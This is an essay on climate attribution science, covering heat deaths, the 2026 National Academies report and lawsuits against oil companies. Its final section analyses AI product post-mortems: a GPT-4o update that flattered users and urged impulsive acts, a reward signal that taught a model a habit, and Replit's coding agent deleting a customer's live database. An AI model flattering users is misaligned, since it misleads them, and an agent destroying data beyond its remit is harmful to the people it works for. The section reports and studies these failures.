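The difference matters because people use these reports to ask for money. National Geographic's *If Climate Change Contributed to Nepal’s Floods, Should Polluters Pay?* (2026) reports that on 31 August Nepal requested 20 million dollars from the United Nations' loss and damage fund, which supports victims of climate change. It calls attribution studies key evidence for such claims. World Weather Attribution's report supports Nepal's argument that warming is making its mountains more dangerous, but the fund cannot use it to determine what share of the estimated 4.8 billion dollars in recovery costs is due to emissions.

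## The European heatwave of June 2026 and its deaths

Two months before the collapse in Nepal, western Europe had its most severe heatwave on record. A high-pressure system settled over the region from about 18 June, drew in hot air from North Africa and kept the sky clear. According to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026), France broke its record for the hottest day two days in a row, and the UK's June record rose from 35.6°C to 37.7°C. Heat is easier to attribute than the rain in Assam or the rockfall in Nepal, because Europe has long temperature records and warming affects temperature directly. Researchers therefore estimated how many people climate change had killed, as well as how it had affected the weather.

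World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) appeared on 26 June, the day the UK reached its new record. The heatwave was still under way, so the team relied partly on forecasts. It studied the three hottest days and the three hottest nights of June, averaged over an area reaching from parts of Spain and Italy to parts of Norway and Sweden. It compared the present climate with that of 1976, when the world was about 1.1°C cooler, and that of 2003, when it was about 0.6°C cooler.

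| | Similar June heatwave in 1976 | Similar June heatwave in 2003 | Likelihood in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 3.5°C cooler | 2°C cooler | About 10 times lower |
| Nights | 2.4°C cooler | 1.3°C cooler | Over 100 times lower |

In the climate of 1976, such heat would have been virtually impossible in June and highly unlikely at any time of year.

The likelihood of such hot nights changed far more than that of such hot days, even though the nights warmed less, because the hottest nights vary less from year to year. With the earlier approximation PR = exp(ΔI/s), the figures for 2003 give an s of about 0.9°C for days and less than 0.3°C for nights.

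### Why 1976 and 2003

World Weather Attribution usually compares the present with the late nineteenth century. For this study it chose two years with famous heatwaves that many readers remember. One was 1976, which British newspapers were already citing as a summer when people coped with heat without any fuss, and the comparison let the team address that claim directly. Good temperature data also exist for both years, so the team did not have to extend its curves back to a period with few thermometer measurements.

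However, comparing 2026 with either year leaves out the human-caused warming that had already happened. About a fifth of the 1.4°C of global warming to date had occurred by 1976, and more than half by 2003. If Europe's hottest June days have always warmed in proportion to the planet, the 3.5°C increase since 1976 implies an increase of about 4.5°C since pre-industrial times. Different baselines also make studies hard to compare. The South China Morning Post reported that the group had estimated a difference of 4°C from 1900 for a French heatwave in June 2019. Someone who compares this with the 3.5°C for 2026 might conclude that the effect of climate change had shrunk.

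The 4.5°C could be too high, though, because some of the warming since 1976 only reversed an earlier man-made cooling. Europe cleaned up its air after 1976, removing particles that had reflected sunlight and cooled the continent. A world without industry would have had neither these particles nor the greenhouse gases. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated that the heatwave would have been about 3.2°C cooler without climate change, according to IntelliNews' *Europe's June heat wave is most severe ever recorded*. This is slightly less than World Weather Attribution's figure for the change since 1976 alone.

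### One study, several numbers

News agencies reduced these results to single figures, which differed. St. John (2026), in *Europe is warming twice as fast as the rest of the planet*, reported for the Associated Press (AP) that the heat was 200 times more likely than 20 years ago. Reuters gave a figure of 100 times for night-time temperatures, in a report published by the Miami Herald as *Europe's heatwave 'virtually impossible' without climate change, scientists say* (2026). AP did not separate days from nights, so its readers could not tell that the daytime heat had become only about 10 times more likely.

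The figure of 200 does not appear in World Weather Attribution's summary, but it may have come from the closing paragraph, which describes such events as "tens to hundreds of times more likely since only 2003" without separating days from nights. Polskie Radio (2026) made the opposite mistake. Its subheading gave a tenfold increase for nights, while the text below correctly gave a 100-fold increase.

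Both agencies also reported that the heat would have been impossible, or virtually so, without climate change, whereas the study's claim was about the climate of 1976. The agencies' version is probably true as well, since a world without any human influence would probably have been cooler still, but the team had not calculated that. Reports also differed on the method. Carbon Brief described a comparison using climate models, while AP described an analysis of observed and forecast temperatures, which could not by itself identify the cause of the change.

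### Comparisons with similar weather

Zanchi, Holmberg and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic climate change amplified the June 2026 Western European heatwave*, used ClimaMeter's method of searching the past for similar weather. They found that such weather patterns are now up to 2.5°C warmer than in 1950–1987. That is the largest change on their map, and the change in Paris and London was at most 1.5°C. The 2.5°C figure is lower than 3.5°C partly because their recent examples come from 1988–2025, when the climate was on average cooler than in 2026. They also found that such high-pressure systems now last longer, and that natural variation in the Atlantic probably contributed to this one.

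A similar search for Germany gave a larger estimate. For each day of the heatwave's peak, Ionita and Nagavciuc (2026), in *The June 2026 heatwave established a new benchmark for early-summer heat*, picked the 25 most similar days since 1970. They concluded that temperatures would have been 3–4°C lower under comparable weather patterns in the recent past. Their method attributes any difference that the weather pattern does not explain to warming. This probably overstates the effect, because a record-breaking heatwave would be hotter than the average of its 25 closest matches even in an unchanging climate. Dry soil or a poor match could also account for some of the difference.

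### Why measurements and climate models disagree

In July, a team from Imperial College London, the Met Office and other institutions published *Climate change increases heat-health risks from 2026's May and June heatwaves* (Barnes, Clarke and colleagues, 2026). They analysed three-day average maximum temperatures over England and Wales during the heatwaves in late May and late June. They estimated that heat like May's occurs about once every 580 years in May, but once every two years at any time of year. Heat like June's occurs about once every 100 years in June and about once every 20 years at any time of year.

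The table compares their results for heat like that of June 2026 at any time of year. The measurements come from ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather also used for the Pacific Northwest.

| Evidence | Climates compared | Change in intensity | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 2026 and 1976 | 3.3°C (2.0–4.4) | 22 (3.4 to infinity) |
| Measurements | 2026 and pre-industrial | 4.2°C (2.6–5.5) | 62 (4.6 to infinity) |
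| Climate model | 2017–2024, with and without human influence | 1.7°C (1.5–1.8) | 5.7 (4.5–7.3) |

The measurements imply that the heat has intensified about two and a half times as much as in the model. Barnes and colleagues note that the uncertainty ranges overlap, but they compare the model's estimate of all human influence with the measured change since 1976 only. If the measured change also starts from pre-industrial times, the ranges for intensity don't overlap, at least in the ERA5 dataset. A rarer, 1-in-100-year heatwave has become about 20 to 250 times more likely since 1976, depending on which of four temperature datasets is used.

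Part of the gap comes from the methods. The model represents 2017–2024, not 2026, but the world warmed by only about 0.15°C in between. Even if the hottest days warmed three times as fast, that would explain less than half a degree of the gap. The researchers also let the width of the temperature curve change for the model but kept it fixed for the measurements.

The more important reason is that Europe's hottest days have warmed faster than climate models predict. Callahan and Dessler (2026), in *Guest post*, show that the hottest June day of 2026, averaged over France, was in line with model projections for the 2070s. They suggest that cleaner air and changes in atmospheric circulation explain the faster warming, and that models represent circulation poorly.

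Which figure is more accurate depends largely on whether emissions caused those changes in circulation. If they did, the model misses part of the human influence and its estimate is too low. If the changes were natural, the trend in the measurements overstates the human influence. Barnes and colleagues consider the model's result conservative, and the climate scientist Michael Mann told AP that all such assessments underestimate the role of climate change. This is plausible, but model error may not explain the whole gap. The Met Office's *More than 2,700 excess deaths estimated in England and Wales* gives the higher estimate, that climate change added 3–4°C to maximum temperatures.

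### From temperatures to deaths

Impact attribution extends the comparison from the weather to its consequences. Doctors seldom record heat on death certificates, because it usually kills people by worsening an existing illness, such as heart disease. Researchers therefore estimate heat deaths as follows:

1. They use past records of deaths and temperatures to draw a temperature-mortality curve. It is usually U-shaped. In France, the fewest people die when the day's high is around 20°C. Barnes and colleagues used curves for four age groups in nearly 35,000 small areas of England and Wales, based on deaths between 2000 and 2019.
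2. They read off the relative risk, RR, at the observed temperature. This is the death rate at that temperature divided by the rate at the best temperature. The share of deaths due to heat is 1 − 1/RR, which has the same form as the FAR. They multiply this share by the usual number of deaths.
3. They subtract the warming due to climate change from the observed temperatures and repeat the calculation.
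4. They subtract the second number of heat deaths from the first.

Suppose 100 people in a city die on a day with the best temperature, and the curve gives 120 deaths at the observed temperature and 112 at the counterfactual one. Heat killed 20 people and would have killed 12 without climate change. The other eight deaths, or 40% of the heat deaths, are attributable to climate change.

Researchers had attributed heat deaths to climate change before, but usually years after the event. For the summer of 2003, Mitchell's study attributed 506 of 735 heat deaths in Paris to climate change, a much larger share than in London. The first rapid study came in July 2025, a week after a heatwave had ended, according to PreventionWeb's *Climate change tripled heat-related deaths in early summer European heatwave*. It covered 12 European cities over ten days and found that climate change had made the heatwave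 1–4°C hotter, depending on the city. The researchers estimated that about 2,300 people had died, 1,500 of them because of climate change, as Dawn reported. About 800 would have died without climate change, so it nearly tripled the toll.

### The deaths of 2026

Barnes and colleagues applied the method to the two heatwaves of 2026:

| England and Wales | Heat deaths | Due to climate change | Share |
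|---|---|---|---|
| 21–29 May | 553 | 327 | 59% (36–75%) |
| 18–28 June | 2,183 | 825 | 38% (22–53%) |

Climate change killed more people in June but accounts for a smaller share of the deaths. Suppose, for simplicity, that heat deaths rise in a straight line above some threshold, and that climate change added 1.5°C. Climate change then accounts for 60% of the deaths if the temperature is 2.5°C above the threshold, but only about 38% if it is 4°C above, because more people would have died anyway in the more extreme heat. Tandon cites a study of the 2021 heatwave in British Columbia that attributed only 11–15% of the deaths to climate change, although World Weather Attribution had called that heatwave virtually impossible without it.

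The share also depends on how much warming the researchers subtract. Barnes and colleagues subtracted about 1.5°C, the warming of average May and June temperatures, and gave measurements and climate models equal weight. The measured warming of the hottest days is more than twice as large. In the straight-line example, subtracting 3°C would raise the share for June from 38% to 75%. The disagreement between measurements and models therefore affects the number of deaths attributed to warming. Barnes and colleagues describe their shares as conservative.

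Under the assumptions behind the probability of necessity, the share is also the average probability that a heat death would not have happened without climate change. It is above the civil-law threshold of one half in May and below it in June, but the ranges for both months include one half.

Other researchers and agencies estimated total heat deaths without separating out the part due to climate change. The next table shows some of their figures for June, most of which Tandon collected, beside the estimate for England and Wales.

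| Place | From registered deaths | From temperature-mortality curves |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5,753 (22–28 June) | 5,120 (22–28 June) |
| France | 2,025 (22–28 June) | 2,766 (12–29 June) |
| England | 2,124 (21–28 June) | 2,183, including Wales (18–28 June) |
| Europe | 10,650 in 27 countries (22–28 June) | 13,975 (15–28 June) |

### Objections to the death estimates

Oxford academics argued in a blog post that the provisional national death figures did not show the 2,700 deaths in England and Wales. The broadcaster GB News quoted their claim that "Modelling tells us nothing". Garyfallos Konstantinoudis, one of the modellers, replied that it was important to wait for the official analysis by the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA).

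UKHSA's *Interim heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2026), published on 30 July, put the total for both heatwaves at 2,877 deaths (range 2,476 to 3,278). Antonio Gasparrini, another of the modellers, called the two results "spectacularly close". The totals and the June figures are close, but the May figures are less so. Without Wales, the modelled estimates are about 523 for May and 2,085 for June, compared with UKHSA's 753 and 2,124. The model may have underestimated deaths in May because it assumes that heat is equally dangerous in every month, although people are less used to it early in the season.

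Estimates that agree in one country also may not agree elsewhere. *European heatwave* (Redmond-King, 2026) comments on a rapid analysis that suggested more than 20,000 deaths across Europe between 22 and 28 June, but only 862 in the UK. The European figure was about twice the later estimate from registered deaths in 27 countries, and the UK figure was less than half of UKHSA's estimate for England alone.

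The contrast between modelled and counted deaths is also less sharp than the critics suggest, because statisticians can count how many people died in a hot week but have to estimate how many would have died without the heat. Germany's statistics agency compared 23,932 deaths with an average of 18,179 for the same week in 2022–2025, and the difference depends on which years are used. During the pandemic, the World Health Organization cut its estimate of Germany's excess deaths from 195,000 to 102,000 after statisticians criticised its assumptions. Researchers can check the modelled total against registered deaths, but they cannot check the share due to climate change this way, because the number of deaths in a cooler world can only be estimated.

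Another objection is that the curves predict too many deaths if people have adapted to heat since 2000–2019, through better homes, hospitals and habits. France greatly reduced its heat deaths after 2003, but Callahan and Dessler's curve for France uses deaths from 2004 onwards, so it includes much of this improvement. For England, the close match with UKHSA's total suggests that recent adaptation has not made the curves badly wrong.

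The calculation doesn't account for differences in adaptation. It gives the cooler world the same curve as the real one, but people who had experienced less heat would probably cope with it less well. Barnes and colleagues found high death rates in June in the West Midlands and the South West, and suggest that areas less used to extreme heat may be less prepared for it. If the same is true of a cooler England, the calculation underestimates deaths in the cooler world and so somewhat overestimates the number due to climate change.

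Heat may mainly kill people who would have died soon anyway. About 60% of the estimated deaths in England and Wales were among people over 85. If heat only brings deaths forward by a few weeks, fewer people than usual should die in the weeks that follow. Barnes and colleagues' curves include delayed effects, so their estimates can account for a shortfall that comes soon enough after the heat, but not a later one.

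UKHSA's usual method has the opposite problem. It compares deaths during the heat with those in the 14 days before and the 14 days after, so if fewer people died than usual afterwards, the baseline would be lower and the heat would look deadlier. This did not affect the estimate for June 2026, because UKHSA could use only the days before.

Even if many deaths came only slightly early, the heat still caused them. But a death toll counts someone who lost three weeks of life the same as someone who lost ten years, so the years of life lost would require a separate estimate.

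## The National Academies report of 2026 and attribution in court

In mid-July 2026, the US National Academies published *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts*, their second assessment of event attribution. Fourteen experts led by James Hurrell, an atmospheric scientist at Colorado State University, wrote it. In the first assessment, in 2016, a committee had concluded that scientists could estimate the influence of climate change on some kinds of event, such as heatwaves, drought and heavy rain, according to Eurasia Review's *Extreme Weather Events In Context Of Climate Change*. By the time the second was published, cities, states, tribes and one bereaved daughter were suing oil companies over climate damage, and people on both sides expected judges to take notice of it.

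### What the committee found

The committee is most confident about extreme heat and cold, followed by heavy rain over large areas. According to the National Academies' news release *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), confidence is lowest where records are short and for thunderstorms and tornadoes, which are too small for most global climate models to simulate. The science magazine Eos reported that the committee also has low confidence in attributing a specific hurricane or wildfire.

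Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* seems to contradict this, because it lists the intensity of tropical storms and dangerous fire weather among the areas of high confidence, but high confidence about a type of weather doesn't imply high confidence about one disaster. Scientists can attribute the more frequent hot, dry weather that drives large fires to warming, but how a single fire behaves also depends on vegetation and much else. A chart in the report compares how well scientists understand warming's effect on each type of event with how confidently they can attribute a single case. Judging by the description in VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather*, confidence in attributing a single case is lower than understanding for every type, even heat.

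The committee's main recommendations are:

- Researchers worldwide should develop a common framework with recommended methods.
- They should apply several methods to the same event more often, as a few teams did for Storm Boris.
- Programmes that routinely publish rapid studies should arrange periodic peer review.
- Modellers should develop higher-resolution global models that can simulate intense local storms.
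- Researchers should improve the data and models behind impact attribution, especially for poorer countries and for disasters in which one hazard sets off another.
- They should design studies together with the local people who will use them.

Periodic review of a programme does not require peer review of every study before its release, so it would not have delayed the 2021 headline about the Pacific Northwest. But reviewers might have asked the team beforehand what it would do if a heatwave exceeded the upper limit of its curve.

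### The campaign against the panel

The panel first met in private on 4 November 2024. That day, Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accused the Academies of "stealth advocacy in support of climate litigation". He objected to two members who worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental group, or with World Weather Attribution. The leaders of both groups had publicly supported climate lawsuits.

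According to *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026), Argus Insight then sent at least nine records requests to public universities where panel members worked. The firm researches its clients' opponents, and it is unclear who hired it. Argus obtained hundreds of pages, including a meeting agenda with a "guiding" question about how the study could help people apply attribution science in litigation.

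Two people left the panel. Monica Sanders, a Georgetown law professor who was consulting on a climate case, resigned in November 2024 because she did not want to expose the panel's work to demands for documents. Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists left on 2 January 2025, the day an oil industry website repeated Pielke's objections to her.

The pressure continued after publication. The House science committee threatened a subpoena on the day the report appeared, according to POLITICO's *New climate report adds fuel to billion-dollar legal fight* (2026). In late August, the House Oversight Committee's *Follow up Letter to NAS President Shubin* (2026) complained of bias and quoted the report's statement that attribution science is "potentially relevant to several legal issues". Otto had faced a similar campaign in 2025, when critics opposed her role in the next UN climate assessment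 (Clark, Schonhardt and Harvey, *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author*, 2025).

Pielke's suspicion had some basis. The agenda mentioned litigation, and the National Science Foundation, which helped pay for the study, had announced that the work "may inform legal and financial consequences". But the committee made no recommendations about how courts should use the science. A panel that discusses the legal uses of a method can still assess the method fairly, and the documents described so far do not show that anyone changed a scientific finding to help a plaintiff.

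### Pielke's argument and the replies to it

Pielke's criticism of the science matters more than his criticism of the panel. In its strongest form, it starts from the fact that Allen had lawsuits in mind when he proposed the method in 2003. A researcher who hopes to help a plaintiff can choose the event, area, number of days and baseline year, and each choice can raise the probability ratio without the researcher saying anything false. Publishing before peer review adds to the risk of bias. The Cato Institute cites a real-time study of Hurricane Florence in 2018, whose estimates fell about tenfold in the peer-reviewed version.

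The other half of the argument is that attribution studies have to meet a lower standard than the IPCC's. The IPCC asks whether a type of extreme has changed over decades, and then whether humans caused the change. Its latest assessment firmly attributes changes in heat and cold extremes to humans. According to the Cato Institute, it attributes heavier extreme rain to humans in only two regions, northern Europe and central North America, and finds limited evidence of any trend in river floods, tornadoes or hail. Even with very high emissions, the IPCC does not expect the change in river floods to stand out from natural variability before 2100. Yet researchers already publish findings of human influence on single floods. Pielke defends the IPCC's higher standard because it is "so very easy for us to see patterns in randomness".

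Hurrell, who has worked in climate science for 36 years, told POLITICO that the field began as an attempt to understand climate change and its effects, not for "use in legal cases". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fossil Fuel Industry Disinformation Attack* replies to critics that the IPCC assesses and uses peer-reviewed attribution studies. Davide Faranda, a French climate physicist, told Inside Climate News that researchers now test the same event with independent methods and can be more confident when the results agree.

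These replies answer only part of the criticism. Independent methods do not help if everyone studies the same unrepresentative selection of disasters. But a suspect motive does not make a result wrong, and World Weather Attribution does publish null results, as it did for Assam.

The IPCC's standard of proof is also not obviously the right one for a court. It is set high to avoid false alarms, so it misses many real changes. A civil court normally treats a mistake in the plaintiff's favour as no worse than one in the defendant's, so it needs the best estimate of the probability, not proof that a trend has passed a strict statistical test. Pielke's argument is strongest for floods and hurricanes and weakest for heatwaves, where the IPCC has both found the trend and attributed it to humans.

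### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a civil case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. As with the collapse in Nepal, evidence of general causation is not enough, and the plaintiff must also show that the cause produced this particular harm, which lawyers call specific causation. The National Academies' findings mostly help with general causation. The natural test for specific causation is the civil-law threshold mentioned earlier, a FAR above one half.

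The FAR of at least 0.993 for the Pacific Northwest heatwave is for a regional temperature of 39.7°C, not for a death. Without climate change, the temperature would almost certainly not have reached that level, but in the same weather it might have reached about 37.7°C. That is well above the previous record of 34.0°C, and many of the same people would have died. The study of British Columbia mentioned earlier attributed only 11–15% of the heat deaths there to climate change. A jury could therefore hear both figures in one trial, one far above the threshold of one half that a plaintiff has to pass and the other far below it. The second is closer to what the family of someone who died has to prove, although an average for a whole province does not establish what caused one person's death.

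A judge must also admit the evidence before a jury can hear it. Under the Daubert standard, which applies in federal courts and many state courts, judges consider factors such as whether scientists widely accept the method. Patrick Parenteau, a law professor who has advised a firm working on climate cases, told POLITICO that the Academies' reputation for neutrality "goes a long way" towards getting such evidence admitted. Doug Kysar of Yale Law School was more reserved. He said the report "might matter in litigation" because it emphasises the rigour of existing findings.

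### From climate change to one company

A plaintiff who proves that climate change killed someone has still not proved that a particular oil company caused the death. World Weather Attribution removed all human influence on the climate from its calculations, rather than one firm's emissions. Two studies published in *Nature* in 2025 tried to isolate the effect of individual companies' emissions.

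Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, linked individual companies' emissions to economic losses. They counted emissions from both a company's operations and the burning of its products, and used a simple climate model to estimate the global temperature with and without those emissions. They used the difference to estimate how much hotter the five hottest days of the year had become in each region, and how much this had reduced economic growth. They concluded that emissions linked to Chevron had very likely caused between 791 billion and 3.6 trillion dollars of heat-related losses from 1991 to 2020. The total for 111 large producers was about 28 trillion dollars.

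The upper figure for Chevron is more than four times the lower one, so a judge could not easily use the range to set damages. The calculation also removes Chevron's emissions without accounting for other companies that might have sold the oil instead. If competitors would have replaced half of it, removing Chevron would have prevented only about half of the warming attributed to it. Chevron's lawyers can also argue that its customers burned most of the fuel. Climate models cannot determine how to divide the blame between a producer and a driver, because that is a legal and moral question.

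Yann Quilcaille and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, examined 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and 180 fossil fuel and cement producers. They found that climate change had made the median heatwave of 2000–2009 about 20 times more likely, and the median heatwave of 2010–2019 about 200 times more likely. About a quarter of the heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without climate change. The 180 producers accounted for half of the increase in heatwave intensity since the late nineteenth century. Each producer's emissions alone were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in a pre-industrial climate.

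These counts overlap heavily. A quarter of 213 is about 53, so if each of 180 producers made at least 16 such heatwaves possible, most of the heatwaves must be included in many producers' counts. A heatwave that a producer made possible may also still be very unlikely, because for heat near the upper limit of the temperature curve, very slight warming can raise the probability from zero to just above zero.

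The curve used earlier for the Pacific Northwest shows how hard it is for one company to reach the legal threshold. As before, σ is 1.7°C, ξ is −0.2 and the return period today is 1,000 years. The table gives the effect of removing different shares of the 2°C that climate change added.

| Share of the warming removed | Temperature change | Probability ratio | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.06°C | 1.15 | 0.13 |
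| 14% | 0.28°C | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1°C | 24 | 0.96 |

A company responsible for 3% of the warming has a FAR of 0.13, well short of one half. A group responsible for 14% would just reach one half, but only for the temperature and not for any death. A single company's FAR also doesn't show how much it should pay. If 33 companies had each caused 3% of the warming, their FARs would add up to more than 4, or over 400% of the risk. Their contributions in degrees add up to the warming they caused together, so they are a better basis for dividing the costs. When many parties contribute to one harm, some American courts ask whether each was a "substantial factor" in it. A company can be a substantial factor even if the harm would have happened without it.

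Legislators can avoid the question of specific causation. New York passed a law in 2024 to collect 75 billion dollars from fossil fuel companies in proportion to their emissions between 2000 and 2024. A company with 3% of those emissions would have owed 2.25 billion dollars, without anyone having to attribute a particular storm to it. But on 31 August 2026 a federal court held that the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, overrode the New York law, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026).

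### The death of Juliana Leon

On 28 June 2021, the third day in a row above 100°F (38°C), Juliana Leon was driving home from a doctor's appointment in Seattle. Someone later found her unconscious in her parked car with the windows down, and nobody could revive her. The medical examiner gave hyperthermia, or overheating, as the cause of death, according to *Big Oil one step closer to facing trial for Washington woman’s death* (2026) by the Center for Climate Integrity, a group that supports lawsuits like this one against oil companies.

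Her daughter, Misti Leon, sued ExxonMobil, BP, Chevron, Shell and other companies in May 2025. A lawyer for Chevron told NPR (2025) that the suit was "contrary to law, science, and common sense". Leon's argument, set out in the Climate Litigation Database's *Leon v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2025), has four steps:

1. The companies knew that their products would heat the planet, and misled the public about it.
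2. The deception delayed measures to limit climate change and adapt to it.
3. The additional warming contributed to the heatwave of 2021.
4. The heat killed Juliana Leon.

The medical examiner's finding supports the fourth step, and attribution studies bear on the third. But World Weather Attribution compared the real world with one without human influence on the climate, whereas Leon's argument requires a comparison with a world in which the oil companies had been honest. People would still have burned a great deal of oil in that world. Under the curve above, honesty would have had to prevent about 0.28°C of local warming for the FAR to reach one half. No climate model can estimate the effect of the deception. It could be larger than a company's own share of emissions, because a campaign that delays regulation affects everyone's emissions, or much smaller, if governments would have acted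 slowly anyway. In another climate suit, a judge in North Carolina ruled that the questions would force a jury into "utter conjecture", according to Law360's *State Climate Change Tort Tracker*.

Leon has a legal reason to base the case on alleged deception, even though this makes causation harder to prove. The companies argue that federal law bars states from regulating emissions that cross their borders. Orrick's *Reply in Support of Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues on their behalf that the claims rest on the combined effect of emissions from every country, whatever Leon calls them. Maryland's highest court accepted a similar argument in March 2026. But on 8 July, Judge Matthew Lapin in Seattle let Leon's case proceed because "these claims are not about regulating emissions". He limited it to failure to warn and deceptive marketing in Washington State.

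Lapin also wrote that he was "skeptical" that Leon could prove causation, but found that she had alleged enough for the case to continue. In August he clarified that where his order referred to whether the heat dome (the ridge of high pressure that traps the heat) "would have occurred", he had meant whether it would have "occurred as it did". This correction brings the court's question closer to what attribution studies can answer, since climate change made the heat worse but did not create the weather pattern on its own. Hiar and colleagues quote a stronger claim by Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, in its own suit over the same heatwave: that the heat dome itself would not have occurred without climate change. The county's *First Amended Complaint* also cites a study that found heat of this intensity virtually impossible without climate change.

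Leon's suit now has fewer defendants. In July the court dismissed a pipeline company that did not sell fuel. It also dismissed ConocoPhillips, because Leon had not adequately connected the company's business in Washington to the heatwave. In September Leon agreed with BP, Chevron, Phillips 66 and Shell to drop her claims against them. The remaining defendants are two ExxonMobil companies and TransMontaigne Partners. The defendants had already announced that they would ask an appeals court to review Lapin's refusal to dismiss the case. As of late November, the Climate Litigation Database listed no later decision, and no court had ruled on whether the companies caused Juliana Leon's death.

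Multnomah County's suit for more than 51.5 billion dollars survived more than a dozen motions to dismiss in early November, according to the Center for Climate Integrity's *Oregon county’s Big Oil lawsuit moves toward discovery and trial*. Two Native American tribes in Washington are due to go to trial with similar claims in February 2028, according to Law360's *Oil Titans Denied 2029 Trial Date In Wash. Tribes' Climate Suits*.

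The US Supreme Court could end many of these cases before a jury hears any attribution science. On 5 October 2026, eight justices heard *Suncor v. Boulder*, in which oil companies argue that federal law prevents local governments from suing them for climate damage in state courts. The science itself is not at issue. The justices appeared divided, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026). Kusnetz (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that their ruling could decide the fate of more than two dozen similar claims. It will probably come in 2027.

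## Two AI product failures of 2025: a flattering chatbot and a deleted database

Nobody can rerun the summer of 2021 to see what would have happened if oil companies had been honest, but software developers can often remove a suspected cause from a product and see whether the problem goes away. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Three months later, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a database.) Both companies responded within days, but a quick fix does not always identify the cause.

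### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

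OpenAI published its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison criticised it as "relatively thin", but later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared the company's second, published on 2 May, to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

According to the second post-mortem, OpenAI makes such an update by training the model on examples of good responses, then having it write new ones. OpenAI scores these with several reward signals and trains the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

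OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the model more agreeable still. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. It described all this as an early assessment.

OpenAI's published guidelines for the model discourage sycophancy, but the company had no pre-release test for it. The results of its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The trial was weak evidence, because such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to earn those ratings would be expected to do well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

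### What the withdrawal shows

The restored version is close to a real counterfactual, since it is the same product without the update. But OpenAI did not publish how often answers were sycophantic with or without the update, so outsiders cannot calculate a probability ratio. The company also changed the system prompt before it restored the old model, so comparing conversations from before and after the episode could mix the effects of the prompt and the model. A cleaner test would compare both versions' answers to the same questions under the same system prompt.

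Even so, the withdrawal is good evidence that the update as a whole made the model more sycophantic, though it doesn't show which change in the update was responsible. Suppose that 5% of answers were sycophantic before the update, 6% with any one of three changes, 8% with any two and 30% with all three. Removing any one change would cut the rate from 30% to 8%, so each has a FAR of 1 − 8/30, or 0.73. The three FARs add up to 2.2, for the same reason that the oil companies' FARs can add up to more than 1. But someone who tested each change separately would see the rate rise by only one percentage point each time.

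This would fit OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial by itself. To test this, the company would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the three changes. Neither post-mortem describes such an experiment.

### Faults that developers traced more precisely in 2026

A less serious problem, ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin", has a better documented cause. The word became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response as in other responses.

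That could have reflected the personality's system prompt, which asked for playful language, so researchers compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the nerdy style tended to score responses with those words higher. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the prompt.

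Removing the personality in March 2026 made GPT-5.4 mention goblins less. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. Removing a prompt therefore doesn't necessarily remove a habit the model has already learned. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models stop mentioning goblins, that alone won't show which measure worked.

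Anthropic had the advantage that its changes did not all arrive at once. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| 4–26 March | Less reasoning by default |
| 26 March–7 April | Less reasoning, and a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning |
| 7–10 April | The bug |
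| 10–16 April | None |
| 16–20 April | An instruction to keep answers short |

The timing helps separate the first two causes, but the instruction was introduced on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic therefore removed lines from the system prompt to measure their effects. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the previous model, a drop that earlier tests had missed. The bug took over a week to confirm because two unrelated experiments had made it harder to reproduce.

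Some users remained unconvinced, and Fortune (2026) quoted complaints that the company had "gaslit" them by denying the problem for weeks. Even a precise post-mortem is a company's account of its own mistakes, and outsiders usually lack the records to check it.

### The deleted database

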